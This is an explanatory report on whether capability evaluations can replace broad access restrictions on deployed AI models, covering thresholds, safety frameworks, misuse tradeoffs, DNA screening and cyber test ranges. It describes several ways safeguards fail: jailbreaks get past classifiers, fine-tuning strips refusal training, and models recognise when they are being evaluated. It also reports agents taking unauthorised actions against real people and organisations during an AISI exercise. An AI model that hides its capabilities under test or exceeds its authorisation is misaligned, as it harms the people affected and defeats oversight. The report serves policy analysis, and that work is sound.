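# Whether precise capability evaluations can replace broad access restrictions on deployed AI models

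## What access restrictions and capability evaluations are

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models limit who may use them, and governments have begun to do the same, because some uses could cause grave harm. A model that can help a medical researcher with a difficult laboratory procedure may also be able to help a would-be poisoner with it. Writers on the subject call such a capability dual use because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A limit that stops the poisoner will therefore often stop the researcher too.

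A broad access restriction applies to everyone, or to a large class of people, whatever they want the model for. For example, a company might sell its best model only to a short list of firms. A targeted restriction applies only to deployments, users or uses that someone has judged dangerous, as when a filter blocks questions about making nerve agents but allows other chemistry questions. To target a restriction, a developer has to know what is dangerous. The main tool for finding out is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which in this field mostly covers tasks that could cause serious harm. How far such tests can replace broad restrictions is a question about evidence, and the answer may well differ from one kind of restriction to another.

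### The range of access

A language model is at its core a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Whoever has the file can run the model. Most users never get it. They type into an app, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. The developer has several options between keeping the file private and publishing it, and these differ mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards.

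| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls | What escapes its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Nearly everything, including whether to keep the model at all | Thieves and disloyal insiders |
| Vetted partners | Organisations it has checked | Whom it admits, on what terms, with which safeguards; it can read logs and cut a partner off | What partners do with the answers |
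| Public service with filters | Anyone who signs up | Filters, logs and account bans; it can change or withdraw the model | Who its users really are, unless it checks |
| Fine-tuning through its own service | Customers who supply training examples | The weights; it can screen the examples and test the result | Much of how the altered model behaves |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | The licence, and what it put into the release | Copies, alterations and recall |

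Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on new examples, which can change what it can do and what it refuses to do. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or outputs in a forbidden category. When a classifier flags a request, the service can refuse it or pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a false positive is a legitimate request or user that the safeguards wrongly block. Some developers run trusted-access programmes to reduce false positives, giving weaker safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose have been verified.

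The steps in the table are not evenly spaced. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out that anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training. Even a jailbreak-proof safeguard would therefore offer no protection once the weights were public. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that nobody can retract a downloadable model, and that its developer can no longer see who uses it or for what. The paper cautions against treating access as a single scale from closed to open. It divides access into three components: which parts of a model the developer shares, what people may do with each part, and which groups may do it. Increasing access on one component need not proportionately increase what users can accomplish.

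Excessive caution also has downsides. Kembery and colleagues mention speakers of languages with little training data, who may depend on fine-tuning to get a usable model, and safety researchers, who need deep access to study models. They also concede that work on decisions about access rested largely on theoretical risks and benefits, because few people had measured either.

### What a capability evaluation measures

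The ideal test of whether a model helps people build weapons would recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and ask them to produce and release a particular agent. A control group would get the same equipment, search engines and textbooks, but no model. The difference between the groups would be the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means they have. Nobody can run this experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps but involve a harmless organism. A human expert on a chat channel can play the part of a future model, which reveals where novices need advice. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, and most evaluations in 2024 were of this simple kind.

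Answering a set of biology questions is much easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that fails the questions can hardly manage the advising. Evaluators can then claim to have ruled the capability out, which means showing by tests that the model lacks it rather than merely failing to observe it. A model that passes has shown only that it knows some biology, not that it could guide a novice to a weapon.

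A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, computing time or further training. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that fails in a plain chat window may succeed with a scaffold. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar problems. A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

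### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires more protection. It links test results to decisions through an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer delays release or further development until protective measures Y are in place.

Suppose a developer tests each new model for signs that it could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer sells a model that falls far short of this ability without extra measures. The Carnegie Endowment primer sets two conditions for a model that has the ability. The developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.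 A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous ability soon are promised protection, while people who doubt it will ever arrive expect that little beyond the tests will be needed. Under this arrangement, access restrictions have to wait for evidence of danger.

In practice the evidence is seldom so clear, and developers tend to keep restrictions in place when tests are inconclusive. They apply safeguards while a model still seems to be approaching the threshold, to leave a buffer, and also when they cannot tell whether it has reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the same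 problem. The company's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they end.

### Why a deployment is not the same thing as a model

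A deployment consists of a model together with its tools, filters and users, and each of these affects what can go wrong. For example, a developer could offer the same weights as a chat service with a classifier that filters conversations, as an agent with a scaffold that lets it run programs for a security firm, or as a download that lets users remove the model's refusals.

A test of the model without filters estimates what a thief or a determined fine-tuner could get from it, but may badly overstate what an ordinary customer could get. A test of the filtered service may understate what people could get, because the result no longer holds if the weights leak or someone finds a jailbreak. Kembery and colleagues therefore recommend repeating evaluations for each type of access and comparing expert prompters with beginners.

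The distinction also matters over time, because a developer can connect a new tool or retrain a filter without changing the model's weights. In 2024 Anthropic committed to repeating its comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the interval had previously been three months, which forced teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. During any such interval, people use a system that nobody has tested in its current form.

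### Four claims about what tests can do

The proposal that evaluations could replace broad restrictions bundles together several claims of unequal strength:

1. A test can show that no restriction is needed.
2. A test can show which capability to restrict.
3. A test can show which uses to block.
4. A test, together with checks on people, can show which users to admit.

Testers can show that a model needs no restriction by ruling out the dangerous capability. Their elicitation must be at least as good as an attacker's, and the result must still hold whatever happens after release, which for an open-weight model includes anything a stranger might later do to it. Testers can instead argue that the model's marginal risk is small, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools, including other models. That argument can hold even for a model that is dangerous in absolute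 terms, but it weakens if the other models become unavailable or get better safeguards.

To decide which capability to restrict, a developer needs only a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. If the model is strong in virology and weak in chemistry, for example, the developer can apply safeguards only to virology. Anthropic moved toward this approach in October 2024, when it began to tie safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. The approach assumes that a dangerous skill can be separated from related useful ones.

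When a restriction applies to particular uses, the evaluation tests how well a classifier separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, rather than what the model can do. A developer can therefore run it even on a model known to have dangerous abilities. It measures the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks.

A capability evaluation can at most indicate how much a novice or an expert would gain from using a model. It can't identify the user, so someone must separately establish whether an applicant is a novice or an expert and what they intend to do. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to assess partners' overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use before adjusting its safeguards for them. Such judgements about people and institutions can be wrong even if every capability score is accurate.

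The claims can fail separately. Evidence that nobody can certify a model as harmless doesn't show whether a filter works. A targeted measure that works as designed may still do worse than a broad one if its rare failures are severe enough, and how severe they must be depends on how one weighs misuse against legitimate use.

### From staged release to safety frameworks

The practice of withholding a model to prevent misuse is usually traced to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI time to watch for problems, but it could not take back a version that people had already downloaded. In *Structured Access*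 (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should instead keep the model itself and let people interact with it through a controlled interface, so that developers could prevent harmful uses and stop users from altering the model.

Anthropic linked access to testing in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of if-then commitments published by a major developer. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's early version bound the company more tightly than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" and could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below once protections were in place, whereas Google DeepMind chose the measures at each level case by case. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and lawmakers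 in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. Most such commitments were still voluntary.

### The frameworks in late 2026

Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model in two cases: the model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, or it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it drops the commitment to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones set the pace of development. Williams and Freund report a further reason that bears directly on testing. If crossing a threshold obliges a company to adopt very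 costly measures or to stop, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed.

In the July 2026 edition, version 3.4, Anthropic commits to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, with exemptions for trusted users, on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It promises to delay a model that lacks a strong safety argument only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead over competitors or when they have strong safety measures of their own, though it reserves the right to pause in others. It also acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for "a strong argument" about risk instead. This is more candid than setting a fixed pass mark, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

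A decision that a capability threshold has been met can depend on more than the test of any particular model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that in November 2026 the company declared its threshold for automated AI research met, based on what it expected from future models. One way to meet this threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner also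 reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's own figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Crossing the threshold has little direct effect on customers, since the measures Anthropic attaches to it mostly concern security and the monitoring of its own research.

The new version relies more on public disclosure than on binding promises. Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months and grades itself on public goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked one goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an automated method of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. Williams and Freund, who came to accept the rewrite after initial misgivings, still object that the company largely assesses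 its own work.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he also called for a law that would have government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models and let regulators block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

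## When a targeted measure does better than a broad one

A targeted restriction is better than a broad one only if it prevents nearly as much harm and burdens legitimate users much less. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a method for comparing the two. They define misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents, and they acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as harmful.

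### The Misuse Chain

Their method starts from a sequence of steps they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them. The misuse then causes harm, for example when a fake image spreads on social media, and afterwards other people respond. Society can intervene at each stage by changing which capabilities exist and who has them, limiting the harm, or punishing the culprit and revising the rules.

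Access restrictions belong to the first stage, where Anderljung and Hazell expect interventions to be blunt. A developer who receives a question about breaking into a network can't tell whether it came from the network's own security staff. A mail provider that scans incoming messages for fraud has more information, and a prosecutor with a victim and a suspect has even more. Most law enforcement works at these later stages for that reason. Exceptions include drones with built-in boundaries and treaties that restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons.

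In their view, the case for restricting a capability is strongest when later measures would fail, the potential harm is large, and the restriction leaves most legitimate uses unaffected. Even a broad restriction on an application built to remove people's clothes in photographs would block little legitimate use, because the application has almost no other purpose.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a developer's options in a similar order: a capability evaluation, then refusal training, then limiting access to vetted groups and uses, and finally helping to strengthen society's defences. To choose among the measures that follow the evaluation, a developer has to estimate what each one would prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

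### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and express it as the product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

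The Value Ratio describes what is at stake before anyone intervenes, while the Targetedness Ratio describes how well a measure picks out misuse and how strongly it affects the misuse and legitimate use it catches. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI classifier that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The first part of its Targetedness Ratio is therefore about 2.9, and they doubted that this was good enough.

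Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio in two conflicting ways. Their prose divides the percentage of use value lost by the percentage of misuse harm prevented, so a low ratio would be good. Their equation inverts this, so a high ratio is good, which matches how they treat the ratio elsewhere. The equation's version also fits with the Value Ratio. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm that a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys, and a product above 1 favours the measure.

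The formula leaves out a measure's financial cost and its effects on privacy and freedom, so a decision-maker has to add these separately. It does include indirect effects, both good and bad. Spam filters made email more useful to everybody, while keeping academics away from frontier models would reduce society's ability to scrutinise them. Anderljung and Hazell did not calculate the tradeoff for any real measure and listed such estimates as future work.

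### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Every legitimate user gains the same amount from it, every malicious user does the same amount of harm, and blocking a user removes all of that user's gain or harm.

Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious, and a classifier stops 95% of them and blocks 1% of the rest, giving it a Targetedness Ratio of 95. It stops 95 misusers and blocks 9,999 legitimate users, so it is better than no measure if one misuser does more harm than about 105 legitimate users gain. Because under 1% of the users it flags are malicious, a developer should treat a flag as a reason to ask for more information or fall back to a weaker model, not as evidence of guilt.

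Moving from the classifier to a total ban would stop the 5 remaining misusers and shut out another 989,901 legitimate users, so it is worth doing only if one misuser does more harm than about 198,000 legitimate users gain. The ban has to be compared with the next mildest measure, which here is the classifier. A developer who compared it with doing nothing would get a break-even point of only about 10,000 legitimate users per misuser, and might impose a ban when the classifier would have prevented nearly all of the same harm.

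Now suppose the developer lets blocked users verify their identity and intended use. This restores access for 80% of the wrongly blocked users, about 7,999 people, but also admits 2 of the blocked misusers. Verification is worthwhile as long as the harm from one misuser is less than the benefit to about 4,000 legitimate users.

| Measure | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users blocked | Best choice if one misuser's harm equals the gain of |
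|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Fewer than about 22 legitimate users |
| Classifier with verification | 93 | About 2,000 | About 22 to 4,000 |
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | About 4,000 to 198,000 |
| Total ban | 100 | 999,900 | More than about 198,000 |

### How catastrophe and evasion reverse the result

Even a very unlikely catastrophe can exceed the break-even point of 198,000 if it is large enough. If a legitimate user's gain is worth $100, the ban becomes the best choice once the expected harm from one misuser passes about $20 million. For a $1 trillion epidemic, that happens when each misuser has more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing it with the model's help. Below a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million, verification is no longer worthwhile. No capability evaluation can measure probabilities that small, so for the worst harms the choice rests on judgement.

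Informed people give very different estimates of biological risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the respondents saw one another's forecasts and the results of a laboratory trial with novices, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed. These figures cover all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, and only part of that risk would depend on who can use a given model.

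The classifier's catch rate is also uncertain, because developers measure it on test requests, while real attackers can keep changing their approach. If the classifier caught 50 misusers instead of 95, the break-even point for a total ban would drop from 198,000 to about 20,000. If a jailbreak spread among the misusers and the classifier caught none of them, it would drop to about 9,900. These figures assume that all misusers do equal harm, but those who get through are likely to be more skilled than average, and so more dangerous. The case for verification is similarly sensitive to errors. If verification admitted 20 misusers instead of 2, it would be worthwhile only if one misuser did less harm than about 400 legitimate users gain.

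Other uncertainties favour the targeted measure. If there are 10 malicious users instead of 100, the break-even point for the ban rises to nearly 2 million. Monitoring can't establish the true number of malicious users because it counts only detected misuse. The ban also prevents less harm if misusers can switch to another model, although legitimate users who can switch also lose less.

### Irreversible harm, hidden intent and public rules

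The strongest reason for a broad limit is that some harms, such as an epidemic, can't be undone, whereas a developer can restore the account of a researcher it wrongly blocked. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers altered a drug-design program so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins, including some that it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. There is a good case for acting early because chemical weapons are hard to defend against and punishment comes too late.

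Yet even here Anderljung and Hazell propose a fairly precise measure: a hosted model that withholds compounds above a set toxicity level, an approval process for researchers working on countermeasures, and a log of who received what. They argue that severe harm justifies spending more on good targeting. That argument is sound if a reliable filter can be ready before release; otherwise, a temporary broad limit is easier to defend. Neither measure would have stopped those two researchers, who worked from public data and software, but Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people able to cause harm.

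Broad limits also spare the developer from guessing at intent, but only by blocking the legitimate requests along with the harmful ones. A persuasive email to a stranger may be marketing or fraud, and the text alone may not show which. Early image filters blocked some harmless requests and allowed some harmful ones. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, blocked a request for Joe Biden in a funny hat, while users could get violent images by describing blood as red liquid. A developer can also consider a user's identity and behaviour over time, though this helps least against a careful person who needs only one or two answers.

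Developers may also be unable to separate dangerous skills from useful ones. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, several of whom thought that restricting capabilities could reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Several also questioned whether anyone could isolate a specific capability, or expected skilled programmers to get round the restrictions.

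Another weakness of precise rules is that people can stay just inside them. Anderljung and Hazell compare them to speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are, and note that tax authorities keep quiet about how they detect fraud. Such secrecy is a problem for restrictions based on evaluations, because outsiders can check a test only if they know how it works. A developer can partly address this by publishing the forbidden categories and the filter's error rates, while showing its detection methods only to auditors. Legitimate users would then know roughly what is allowed, though someone wrongly blocked might still struggle to find out why.

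### Tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access to confine the heaviest restrictions to the strongest systems. Tier 1 contains deliberately limited models for learning, which anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 contains frontier systems, whose weights are not public and which only vetted organisations may use, through controlled and logged access.

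An independent body would rate each system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of error in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Dangerous-capability evaluations would carry the most weight at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. The highest tier on any scale decides:

Tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage and safety tier)

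A system offered for teaching but rated Tier 3 for autonomy would therefore go into Tier 3.

The rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it can turn a narrow finding into a broad restriction. A model with dangerous abilities only in virology could end up in Tier 3 for everyone, including people who want it for tax law. The formula for access also leaves out the value of legitimate use. Toh and Jain allow the widest access at which expected risk stays below a regulator's limit, so two equally risky models would get equal access even if one were far more useful. Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff would account for that difference in usefulness.

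The paper is more persuasive on open-weight models. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers stripped out safety training for a few hundred dollars or less, so a test of the original model is weak evidence about the altered versions. They say the important test for any open-weight release is whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. They offer a proposal but no new measurements, and they concede that the proposal relies on a young science of evaluation, that some developers will publish weights regardless, and that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

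### Lost defence and concentrated power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposes proposals to license the development of frontier models. He sees the main danger as the concentration of full access among a few people. A general-purpose model, he reasons, is like a computer or a pen in that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. A regulator that demands a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service. The few people with full access gain a large advantage, which they can use to build even better models, while others try to buy, steal or take control of one. He argues that ordinary liability for misuse will be enough if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, but that an imbalance this large could itself destroy society if AI becomes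 extremely powerful.

Howard's argument is a poor fit for the proposal to replace broad restrictions with targeted ones. A hosted model with an excellent classifier is still a narrow service, and only its owner has full access. Better evaluations could reduce the number of users wrongly blocked without changing the imbalance of power. Howard wants rules for high-risk applications, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and capable models that anyone can download.

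One reply to Howard is that downloadable weights would equalise power less than he hopes, because few people can afford the computing power to run a frontier model at scale. Another is that nobody can withdraw the weights if he proves wrong. Howard also worries about irreversibility, and points to leaded petrol to show that a bad solution can take decades to undo once someone profits from it, but a legislature can still repeal a law, however slowly.

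His advice not to hurry also assumed there was plenty of time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most survey participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

His point about defence is stronger. The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, and independent experts often find problems that a company's own staff miss. Supporters of restrictions can respond by giving defenders access first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes two ways to do this in cybersecurity. Under "Promote Access" a developer gives selected defenders privileged access, and under "Manage Access" it sorts users into detailed tiers. Both need criteria for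 deciding who qualifies, which the paper leaves largely to future research. Any selection will also miss defenders whom nobody thought to include and who would have had access without the restrictions.

### Control points beyond the model

A person with instructions for making a pathogen still has to make it, so controls can also target that step. Howard concedes that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Anderljung and Hazell likewise expect controls on chemical synthesis to matter more than controls on AI in their toxin case.

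In DNA synthesis, the targeted measure is screening, in which the supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks the customer. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes mandatory screening as a rare point of consensus among scientists, technologists and national security experts. Supporters include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

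The United States adopted a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with government-tested software and report suspicious ones. The synthesisers must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

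The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. Biosecurity experts quoted in a Chinese newspaper report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), add that the policy's wording leaves room for evasion, that many older synthesisers are still in use, and that pathogens can be modified without ordering DNA.

Geography also limits screening. ChinaTalk puts about 34% of the world's synthesis providers in China and warns that customers could turn to countries with looser rules. Britain is considering its own screening law, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* notes that a law in one country would be limited in the same way. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggesting that foreign suppliers that want to sell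 in the United States may adopt US standards without a treaty.

ChinaTalk also observes that a screening system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap. The same is true of a classifier or an identity check, which is a reason to use several barriers that fail in different ways. Fewer such barriers are available against cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only a computer and a network connection.

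The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if governments required synthesis companies to screen customers and orders, and developers protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private. These estimates give a rough idea of what combining measures might achieve in biology. The experts' favoured combination includes one broad restriction, a ban on downloading frontier models, alongside targeted checks on requests and DNA orders.

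## Tests of what a model can do

A developer needs some estimate of what its model could help an attacker do before it can choose between a filter, a vetting scheme and a ban. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, describes how developers usually get one. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which resemble the dangerous activity but are safer to run, and try to get the model to do them. The developer takes the agreed precautions if the model can do the tasks, and otherwise assumes that it is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart direct much of their criticism at that last assumption.

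### A simulated network attack, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The simulated attacker already has access to the network and directs an AI agent to do the rest. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a model that stops partway still gets a score. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a person would need about 20 hours to finish.

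AISI built the long chain because its older tests, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", check one skill at a time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. A long chain is much harder to complete, since a model that got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish fewer than one run in five.

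To draw out what the model can do, AISI gives it a simple scaffold and a standard collection of hacking tools. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. In a range exercise that began in July 2026, AISI also gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI explains that internet access let the agents download tools, as a human attacker would, and that disabling the classifiers exposed the agents' underlying capability. With the classifiers on, evaluators could mistake a blocked request for a lack of skill.

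Testing this way has its own dangers. AISI reports that the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs, and that in some runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers compare test results with thresholds in their own frameworks, not with one set by AISI. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model that finishes The Last Ones has automated a complete attack, but on a poorly protected target, so someone still has to judge how well it would do against better-protected ones.

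The faster abilities grow between assessments, the larger the margin for error the developer needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a developer's models followed that trend and it tested them every six months, its margin would have to allow for task length growing about 2.4 times between tests. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, so even that margin would have been too small.

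The developer decides whether to release a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

### What the range leaves out

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that, once given access, Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

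AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. The range has no security staff trying to stop the intruder and few of the tools they would use, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. An agent that a real company would notice and shut out within minutes can therefore still get full marks. AISI described the same gaps in July 2026, but by then it was planning ranges with active defences. The range can also understate the danger, because scores were still rising when the models reached the token limit, and an attacker with more money could run them for longer.

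A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts don't measure a success rate precisely. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still appear more than a third of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version never finished it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

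Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. That is a fair objection to anyone who expected disaster as soon as a model completed the tests. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and attackers have reason to stay unnoticed.

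### Why ruling out is harder than finding

A model that has an ability may still fail a test for it if the testers' elicitation methods are weak. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot set an upper one.

One test measures whether models can exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in the test. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A developer that had relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

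Small numbers of trials make the problem worse. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to get that upper limit below 1%. Even a 1% success rate is not reassuring if an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, because 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. These figures also assume that the attacker's scaffold is no better than the testers'.

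The proxy task can also mislead. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure is reassuring only if causing the real harm requires being able to do the proxy task. A model that fails halfway through The Last Ones might still write a phishing email that gets an employee's password, and a human hacker could carry out the rest of the attack.

They do accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if the testers have an advantage over attackers. A developer can create this advantage by giving testers a version without refusals and letting them fine-tune it, while giving the public only a monitored service. Testers would lose that advantage if the weights leaked, and they may never have had it over a hostile state. A model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes is even harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no tester has found.

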